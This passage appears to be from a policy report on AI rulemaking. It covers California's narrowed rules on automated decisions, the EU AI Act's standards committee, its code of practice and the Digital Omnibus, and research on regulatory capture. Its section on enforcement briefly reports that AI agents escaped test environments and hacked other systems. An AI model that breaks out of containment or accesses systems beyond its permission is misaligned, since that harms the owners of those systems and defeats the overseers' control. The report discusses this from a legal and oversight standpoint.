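|---|---|---|
| First draft, late 2023 | Make a decision, or facilitate a human one | Important decisions; monitoring of workers, students and people in public places; possibly advertising, children's profiles and AI training |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Make a decision, or be a key factor in a human one | Important decisions; monitoring at work, in education and in public places; advertising; some AI training |
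| Final rule, September 2025 | Replace a human decision, or be used without human involvement | Important decisions only, from a shorter list |

The shorter list still includes jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare. It leaves out insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services", which were all in the earlier versions. A business making a covered decision doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can change the result, and there are further exceptions for hiring. The changes didn't all favour business, since the board also deleted an exception for security and fraud prevention.

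Whether California's duties on automated decisions apply now depends on "human involvement". According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the invented hospital moved to California and a manager who met these conditions reviewed every ranking, it would be exempt from those duties. This would be true even if it raised the software's weight to 90%, which would bring it under New York's law because coverage there depends on how much weight the score gets.

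California's test is sensible if people do correct the software. Critics who commented on the May draft cited evidence that people tend to over-rely on automated advice, and warned that companies could avoid the rules as they had avoided Local Law 144. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that a reviewer has to analyse the output, which includes spending the necessary time on it. But it rejected one commenter's request to add "time" and "resources" to the rule. An employer that gives a manager 40 seconds per application can claim that this was enough, and an official would have to prove otherwise.

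### What the cost estimates measure

The agency estimated the rules' direct cost to business over ten years at $9.725 billion before the May changes and $4.835 billion after them. The reduction of nearly $5 billion can't all be attributed to narrowing the rules on automated decisions, because the package also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The audits account for 71% of the remaining cost, and the rules on automated decisions account for 9%, or about $448 million.

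Some of the saving came from a change in how the agency estimated audit hours, which did not relax any duty. The agency decided that all businesses should already be following a recognised cybersecurity framework, because existing law requires reasonable security. It therefore applied a 30% reduction in audit hours to every business instead of only to some.

The number of businesses covered is a better measure of the narrowing. The agency now expects the rules on automated decisions to apply to 5,233 firms, 10% of those subject to the privacy law. It called the drop significant, but the 10% is based on the agency's own "knowledge and expertise" and is not supported by a survey.

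The benefit estimates are even less useful for judging the opt-out. The agency expects $282 billion in benefits over ten years, up from $186 billion before it relaxed the rules, all from avoided cybercrime losses. It couldn't put a price on a tenant's ability to challenge an automated refusal, so the total counts that benefit as zero but includes the full cost of providing it. Comparing total costs with total benefits therefore makes a narrower rule on automated decisions look better.

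### The fight over the drafts

Businesses objected to the agency's authority as well as to the cost. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in February that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. In another comment, which the California Privacy Protection Agency published, the commenter described a business that consults a review website before choosing a plumber. The commenter argued that nobody would call that automated decision-making, even though an algorithm ranked the plumbers.

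The example works well against the 2023 draft but much less well against the 2024 proposal, which mainly concerned important decisions about people. The agency rejected the legal argument that the law covered only fully automated systems. It told a commenter who raised this argument that the voters' delegation was not limited to "solely" automated decisions. By its own reading, the agency could have kept the broader definition but chose not to.

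In February 2025, eighteen California state legislators asked the agency to redraft all the regulations. They pointed out in their letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), that the legislature had considered many AI bills of its own in 2024. In April, Governor Newsom wrote that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. About a week later, the board voted unanimously to put the narrower text out for comment.

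In TechEquity's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups had urged the board to hold firm, arguing that the agency had democratic authority of its own and should go ahead as the voters had directed. EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), apparently the same document, also complained that Vinhcent Le, a board member who favoured strong protections, had been "unceremoniously removed" in January. In comments after the May revision, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and an allied group blamed industry lobbyists and Newsom for weakening every version (EPIC, 2025).

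Consumer Watchdog reports that 70 organisations and individuals submitted 575 pages of comments in the last comment period. The agency made no further substantive changes, and its board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced the state's approval on 23 September. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions, so by December 2026 nobody could yet say how many employers would use the human-involvement test to avoid those requirements.

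### What explains the narrowing in California

The drafts clearly show that the rule became narrower, in both the technology it covers and the uses people can opt out of. The agency wrote that it had changed the definition in response to comments asking for one closer to other jurisdictions' rules, and to simplify implementation "at this time". Business comments were therefore at least part of the official explanation, but no one can show the same for New York.

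It is harder to tell how much each source of pressure contributed. Businesses and their representatives had written 90% of the comments on the drafts before the agency's 2024 listening sessions, according to a CalMatters report on LAist. Newsom wrote in his letter that the governor's office had been raising these concerns with agency staff "over the last year", which would mean since about the spring of 2024, after the first draft came out but before the formal proposal. The change from "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate" could therefore be partly due to private conversations with the governor's office, the business comments, or the fact that the 2023 definition obviously covered far too much. A public record of those conversations would help, but California's procedure doesn't seem to have produced one. The letter became public because journalists obtained it.

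Some of the doubts came from inside the agency. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* strongly criticises the final rules, yet starts its account of the retreat with Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who said the drafts went beyond the statute and burdened business too much. Mactaggart was also the main sponsor of Proposition 24, so he has a decent claim to say what the coalition that enacted it wanted. By that standard, the narrowing might be a correction. But most of the more than nine million people who voted for the measure probably had no view on the difference between "facilitate" and "replace".

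Le's removal is weaker evidence than the open letter suggests. The board voted unanimously in May and July, so one vote against would not have changed either result, though a determined member might have persuaded others beforehand.

Business also failed to get some of what it wanted, which a simple account of capture has to explain. The agency refused requests to drop the rules on automated decisions, to exempt decisions about contract workers and to limit the definition to machine learning. On the day of the final vote, CalChamber (2025) complained that the board had ignored some 400 pages of comments and that "thoughtful requests seem to have fallen on deaf ears". A lobby has reason to understate its success, since it may seek more concessions the next year. Still, if companies had been writing the rules, they would probably not have left 5,233 firms subject to them.

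The most likely explanation is that the governor, legislators and business groups together swayed a board that already had doubts. If so, this was coalitional drift as much as industry influence, because voters had set up a separate agency in 2020 and elected politicians in 2025 wanted to settle AI policy themselves. Under the federal procedure, outsiders would have had less evidence to work from. An early draft like California's from 2023 would normally stay inside the agency, and the president's staff could ask for a narrower definition during White House review, before the public had seen the broader one.

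## The European route through standards committees and a code of practice

Outsiders could follow California's rules from draft to draft. They can see much less of how the European Union fills in the details of its AI law, because many of them come from a private committee that keeps its working papers and its members' employers confidential.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, puts duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems such as hiring software and AI in medical devices, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The Act states most of these duties in general terms and relies on five kinds of document to make them precise.

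### Who can stop each kind of document

| Document | Who writes it | Legal force | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | European Commission | Binding; can change minor parts of the Act | The European Parliament or the Council, by objecting within a few months |
| Implementing act | European Commission | Binding | A committee of national governments, by a weighted majority; Parliament has no veto |
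| Guidelines | European Commission | Not binding | Nobody |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it | National standards bodies, by voting against it; the Commission, by not citing it |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, with companies and others | Voluntary, with no presumption of conformity | The Commission, by finding it inadequate; a company can also decline to sign |

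Changing the type of legal instrument can remove someone's power to block a rule. The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. National governments would have voted on the template because it would have been an implementing act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Companies can now design plans that suit them, but national governments no longer get a vote.

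The Omnibus also gives the Commission a much bigger decision. By August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts specifying which high-risk duties can be limited for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. This requires partly political judgements, such as whether the law on toys protects children as well as the AI Act does. Parliament could reject the Commission's answer, but only with a majority of all its members, counting those who are absent, so the Commission's version stands if politicians are busy or divided. The powers also tend to last. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) gives the Commission a power over machinery that runs for five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

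The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty*. At the time, the high-risk duties were due to start six months later. Guidelines should be quick to issue, because the Commission doesn't need anyone else's consent.

### One duty on its way to becoming a standard

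Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Like "unsafe" in the invented law, "acceptable" gives little guidance to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

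The standards route began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft standards for the AI Act. These two private bodies write European standards for products such as cement and electrical equipment. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the Act's final text. It lists ten areas that the standards should cover, including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

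CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they set up in 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. The convenor of the working group on risk management comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms. Seven Commission officials can attend as observers. They explain the law and point out faults but don't vote or write text, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

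Adopting an existing international standard might have saved the committee time. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for a related duty on quality management but rejected it, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. International management standards generally define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects thousands of women, few of whom are likely to sue. Its maker could honestly record a low risk to its own objectives while causing the harm the Act is meant to prevent.

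When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The committee normally revises the text, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. If the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it and offer it to the Commission.

The Commission compares the standard with the Act and with its own request. For other laws it often pays consultants to do this, but for AI it plans to use its own staff. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. From then on, a company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means an inspector has to prove that its software doesn't meet Article 9, rather than the company having to prove that it does.

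The presumption covers only what the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in a draft of its second request. If the standard explained how to identify risks but left out testing, the company would have to defend its testing without the presumption.

After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a national government can object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. So although Parliament could veto a delegated act that defined acceptable risk, it could only ask the Commission to reconsider its citation of a standard that defined it in the same words.

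### What the Commission can check

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Together, these requirements make a word like "acceptable" awkward.

A draft standard could treat a hiring tool's remaining risk as acceptable if the tool selects women at 90% or more of the rate for men. This leaves little to arbitrary choice, but it plainly interprets the Act. A second draft could avoid interpreting the Act by having each company set its own limit and write down its reasons. One company could then choose 90% and another 60%, and both would get the presumption of conformity. A committee of hundreds of people will probably find the second draft much easier to agree on. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence or resources.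 That is difficult for risk management, which is largely something a company does.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the existing drafts. They complained mainly about the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. This is decent evidence that the final review won't be a formality. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law. An official who would have preferred 95% to 90% could block the first imaginary draft only by finding that 90% breaches Article 9, which offers almost no basis for deciding that.

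The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself under Article 41, as an implementing act, when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards were poor. It was considering issuing guidance to fill the gap in the meantime. National governments would not have a vote on that guidance, though they would on common specifications.

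### Deadlines missed and moved

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. The second gave them until August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start. In September 2025, JTC 21's presentation to national governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026. On that schedule, companies would have received the standards at about the time the duties started, or later.

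The presentation attributes the delays to technical difficulty, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many new members who had never drafted a standard. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated arguments about working methods and who may take part. Smith's earlier post gives the original target as August 2025 and adds that the Commission wanted standards on some subjects that had no established method. Delays are also common in other fields. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, and a revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

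CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the "exceptional measures" that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments, and each draft would go to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The new target for publication was the last quarter of 2026.

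Skipping the vote can delay the fixes that commenters ask for. Normally, a consumer group that finds a gap in the risk management draft can get it fixed before the standard is final. Under the exceptional measures, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard with the gap and address the comment in the next version, which JTC 21 is supposed to start immediately. A US agency that put off answering significant comments until after its rule was final would risk a lawsuit. Still, the boards had to weigh the delay against leaving companies with no standard, and they say they consulted the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations that EU law recognises in standards work.

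As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act. In July, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still described many of the technical standards and guidelines as under development. The standards bodies' latest target is the end of December 2026. Even if they meet it, the standards will have no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited them.

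### The Omnibus postpones the law

The EU's legislators postponed the law's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, which gives delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, education and policing, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

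Under the Commission's original proposal, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products after twelve months. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have started on two backstop dates, which the final law now sets as the start dates for everyone. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the support was ready, the duties would have applied to hiring software from 1 July, five months earlier than they now will.

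Fixed dates give companies less reason to stall the standards. Under the proposal, companies with seats in JTC 21 could have postponed their own duties, at least until the backstop, by arguing over every clause. With fixed dates, companies that slow the committee still face the duties, but without a presumption of conformity. The published reasons for the delay do not include deliberate obstruction. However, Parliament and the Council have already postponed the duties once because standards were late, and a company might reasonably hope they will do it again.

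Companies need time to adopt a standard before the related duty applies. A study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, described in *Making digital regulation work*, estimates that adopting one technical standard takes six to twelve months. It is based on interviews with 23 European AI providers. If the Commission cited the risk management standard at the start of April 2027, the maker of the hiring software would have eight months. That is tight but possible for one standard, and harder if several arrive together. The study also puts a small firm's annual compliance cost at €200,000 or more. Its sponsors were asking for fewer standards and a later deadline, so that figure may be too high.

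The delay also gives companies at least another year to start selling high-risk systems that can be exempt from the new duties. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This helps the maker of a scanner that stays the same for ten years more than it helps a software company that rewrites its product every few months.

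### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Outsiders have to work out such figures person by person, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

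Both could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 42 work for companies, 13 are consultants and 45 come from universities, public bodies and civil society. The group is 55% business if the consultants count as business, but 58% from outside business if they count as independent. Counting them as independent is fair if they speak for themselves and misleading if an AI company pays them to attend. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients, which would settle the matter. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so most people can't check how the experts were classified.

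Small AI companies and anti-lobbying campaigners disagree about how strict the standards should be, but both complain that big companies have too much influence on the committee. *Making digital regulation work* describes large multinationals, often from outside Europe, as dominating the committees while start-ups have little say.

The number of seats is only a rough guide to influence, because attending takes years of work. The EU funds some of that work through annual grants, which average €1.37 million for the consumer association ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants cover standards of every kind, and the unions' grant might pay for three or four full-time specialists in total. ANEC still has experts in every JTC 21 working group and the unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, while ECOS mostly monitors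 the work.

The Commission defends the companies' role on the grounds that they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That is a good reason to let them help design the tests but, as with developers' own frameworks, not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first tried to get the committee's papers through the EU's law on access to documents. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group that covers risk management. The Commission answered in August that it didn't receive minutes directly and held nothing that showed who employed the experts. Several Commission officials can log in to the committee's platform, but the Commission apparently doesn't count the documents they can read there as documents it holds.

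By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups: published affiliations, declared interests, public minutes and more balanced membership. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September and announced it in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

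CEN and CENELEC replied in an annex to the Commission's answer. They are private organisations, and under their internal rules working documents shouldn't be shared outside the participating bodies. But the public enquiry is open to everyone, and they said they had done more than usual for AI, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), covers European and international standards work, with a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the official position of any of the bodies.

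The Commission objected that a conflict-of-interest rule would exclude every expert who works for an AI provider. It probably would, and the committee would be worse without them. But publishing members' affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that demand was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. A list of members' employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

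The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public did have such an interest in seeing finished standards. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court had not ruled on minutes and lists of participants.

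The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 after finding no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman still suggested ways to make the bodies more open, which the Commission doesn't have to follow, and publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

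Any change would come very late for the six delayed drafts, since the small group was due to finish them before the end of the year, but it could help with later versions. The Commission has also proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation (discussed in Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the Council could use this law to make standards bodies publish affiliations.

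### A code for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models took a faster route. Providers' duties began in August 2025, long before any standard could be ready, so the Act directed the Commission's AI Office to arrange a code of practice. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk, and the code explains how.

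The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Almost 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. All participants could send written comments on each draft. The companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs had reason to hear from the companies separately, because the companies would have to carry out the code, but civil society groups couldn't answer technical objections made at workshops they hadn't attended.

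Some commitments got weaker between drafts. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; and the use of AI to automate AI research. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks, and neither discrimination nor automated AI research is among them. There is a reasonable legal argument for dropping discrimination, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. The change also suited companies that didn't want the extra work, and the drafts don't show whether that or the legal argument decided it.

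The code kept the commitment to outside testing, but a developer doesn't need independent evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code also kept the commitment to report serious incidents, with deadlines as short as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The commitment to publish is weaker, since companies give the AI Office their full safety framework and model reports but have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

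The code also leaves developers the hardest decision, which is when a systemic risk is acceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria and has to justify them. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach, but in the EU the AI Office can demand to see the reasoning and challenge it.

Signing the code was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed all of it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

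Signing a code of practice gives a provider less legal protection than complying with a harmonised standard. The European Union's Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and for that reason removed the Commission's power to approve one through an implementing act. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, taking account of the opinion of a board of national representatives, and publish its conclusion. Providers may rely on a code that passes this assessment, but if the Commission suspects a signatory of breaking the Act, it does not have to presume that the company complied.

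The code itself also needed explaining. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined one of its commitments, which requires companies to decide who inside the firm is responsible for systemic risk. The code divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets those terms, compares them with practice in other dangerous industries and ends with a detailed checklist. The statutory duty to reduce systemic risk therefore became a checklist for managers through the code and then the report, but legislators voted only on the statute.

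### Enforcement, and tests that got out

For the first year that the rules applied, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code of practice, so the voluntary code now shapes how officials enforce the law.

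The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms. The office's inspectors may enter business premises in the EU and examine business records. The Omnibus calls for the office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no money.

The first hard case may concern events during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

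Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model before the provider puts it on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still at that stage. The exemption is sensible, because without it a company or university would have to comply with the Act before it could find out whether an experiment worked.

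The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but neither company intended its agents to escape, so the break-ins may not count as such testing.

A better reply depends on which model the agents were running on. If the model was already on sale, the exemption for work done before a model reaches the market has little bearing on the case. If it was unreleased, the company has a good argument that the exemption covers the test itself, but that argument may not protect it after release. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, its provider must assess and reduce risks that stem from its development as well as its use. The Commission could then ask why the containment failed and whether the company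 had fixed it.

A developer could still keep a dangerous model for its own researchers for a year, and on the lawyers' reading, the Act would not cover an escape during that time. The bill from Sanders and Casar would close this gap because its ban also covers development.

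## How industry shapes rules, and how to tell

Businesses wrote most of the early comments on California's automated decision-making rules, and companies hold many of the seats on Europe's AI standards committee. Companies therefore had plenty of chances to influence those rules, but that doesn't show that they made them worse or less strict.

### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that term in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

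Industry can shape rules partly because it has more incentive than the public to pay attention to them. Suppose a loose AI rule saves five developers $200 million each and costs each of 340 million Americans $5 in added risk. The public loses $1.7 billion and the developers gain only $1 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. But each developer would gladly spend a few million dollars on lawyers and lobbyists to get it, while hardly anyone would read a draft regulation to save $5.

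The theory also allows for companies wanting stricter rules, since an established company may prefer a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A licensing system that only the largest developers could afford might therefore be a result of capture, even if safety campaigners also supported it.

Knowing who gained from a rule isn't enough to establish why officials wrote it that way. Wallach, reviewing *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, notes its editors' complaint that most people who allege capture make no effort to establish a specific cause. Under the definition that Carpenter and Moss use, a critic needs evidence of three things:

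- what the public interest required;
- a shift in the rule away from it;
- intent and action by the industry that brought about the shift.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well when a statute is specific. But the word "unsafe" in the invented AI law could support a ceiling of two points or twenty, so a critic who thinks ten is too lax can't use the text to prove that the rule shifted away from the public interest. A vague mandate gives industry more room to influence the rule and makes that influence harder to prove.

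Industry's influence is also hard to establish, because correlation doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) acknowledge in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of research have found correlations between what industry wants and what agencies decide. The same correlations would appear if officials already agreed with the companies, or if lobbyists concentrated on requests they expected agencies to grant.

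### Meetings before there is a proposal

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the official files on 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution from industry. In the roughly four years before proposing each rule, the EPA averaged 84 informal contacts with industry, or one every two or three weeks, compared with about nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The last average means that at least a quarter of the rules involved no informal contact with public interest groups during that period.

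The EPA was not legally required to log these calls, letters and meetings, so the files may omit some. Former staff told the researchers that when officials did keep a log, they recorded contacts regardless of who made them.

Companies sometimes draft regulations themselves. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's own operating practices into a draft regulation with technical data. The 300-page document reached the EPA before the agency had really started work, and the official believed it had a tremendous effect. This can be legitimate, because a company that already runs a plant safely may know how to write a workable rule. But the agency then starts from the company's text, and everyone else has to argue for changes to it.

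Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, looked at the same stage of the much more famous Volcker rule, the part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law that limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Five federal agencies published logs of their meetings about the rule. Between July 2010 and October 2011, the financial industry and its lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the recorded contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, while public interest groups, unions, researchers, two senators who had sponsored the provision and Paul Volcker had 31 combined.

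The figures seem to count each organisation at a group meeting separately, so they measure attendance better than they measure time with officials. Krawiec also found less disagreement within the industry than press reports had suggested. Hedge funds mostly asked for a narrow reading of the rule to protect their own business, though they might have welcomed limits on banks that compete with them. Large institutional investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest at banks, barely took part.

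Neither study can measure what these early contacts achieved. Krawiec's study ends when the agencies published their proposal, and Wagner and colleagues had no earlier EPA draft to compare with the published one. Early lobbying can also persuade an agency to propose nothing, and researchers who collect published rules will miss those cases.

### Control of technical information

Officials have a good reason to take these meetings because they need facts that companies hold. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official who feared "writing rules that are ridiculous" for lack of understanding. The EPA also sent companies formal requests for data, which produced another 86 written communications per rule.

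A company can steer an agency without telling it anything false. In the invented AI law, developers persuaded officials to set the ceiling at ten points by showing that test scores vary by six points from chance alone. Suppose individual novices' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning they typically fall about 15 points from the average. If the test compares 12 novices who use the model with 12 who don't, the gap between the groups' averages has a standard error of about six points. With 300 novices in each group, the standard error is only 1.2 points.

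So the developers' claim is true of the small test, but officials could deal with the noise by either raising the ceiling or requiring a bigger test. The bigger test would cost more and delay releases, which might be reason enough to reject it, but officials can't weigh an option that nobody has mentioned. A competent statistician would spot this omission, but it would be much harder to spot one about the inner workings of a model that only its developer can examine.

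The information gap is wider for AI than it was for air pollution. The EPA could check some of what companies told it against permits from the states, which recorded what pollution controls were already achieving in working factories. An AI developer's unreleased models usually exist only on computers it controls. The developer decides which tests to run on them and which results to publish, and it employs many of the people who could judge whether the tests are any good. The AI Now Institute adds that outside testing often requires rented cloud computing. The main American providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI products, so an agency might have to rent computers from a company it was investigating.

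The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had settled on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations more than four months before Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Anthropic may have told the sponsors this privately, and it had already called publicly for a lower threshold, so there is no sign that it misled anyone. But the public learned this fact, which bears directly on whether the threshold works, only when Anthropic chose to publish it.

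Outsiders can test any model on sale, and they can also study a model's internals if its developer publishes the weights. These options help least with a model that a developer uses only in-house.

### What gets into the final rule

Researchers can look for industry influence by comparing an agency's proposed rule with the comments it received and the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) did this for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

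The air pollution rules fit the same pattern. Industry sent 81% of the comments. Public interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made about 13 significant changes to each proposal, and 83% of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Wagner and colleagues couldn't separate large changes from small ones, and the people who classified the changes often disagreed with each other. They agreed least about which changes favoured public interest groups, with an agreement score of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

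Agencies also have a legal reason to prefer weakening changes. If an agency adds a requirement that the public had no chance to discuss, it may have to hold another comment period, while deleting a requirement is usually safe. Wagner and colleagues doubt that agencies propose tougher rules than they want in order to bargain, because courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry.

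The number of comments on one side seems to matter much less than their content. Before the agencies proposed the Volcker rule, a council of financial regulators received about 8,000 letters on it, and 91% were versions of one form letter. The other letters from private individuals averaged 86 words, and one was just the word "regulate". Letters from industry trade groups averaged 4,027 words and were full of statutes, cases and data.

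In *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, Guseva, Hutton and colleagues (2026) studied more than 81,000 comments and 5,600 meetings on 453 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, proposed between 1995 and 2024. Small investors sent most of the comments, but the SEC was more likely to use input from sophisticated participants. The volume of comments did not explain the results.

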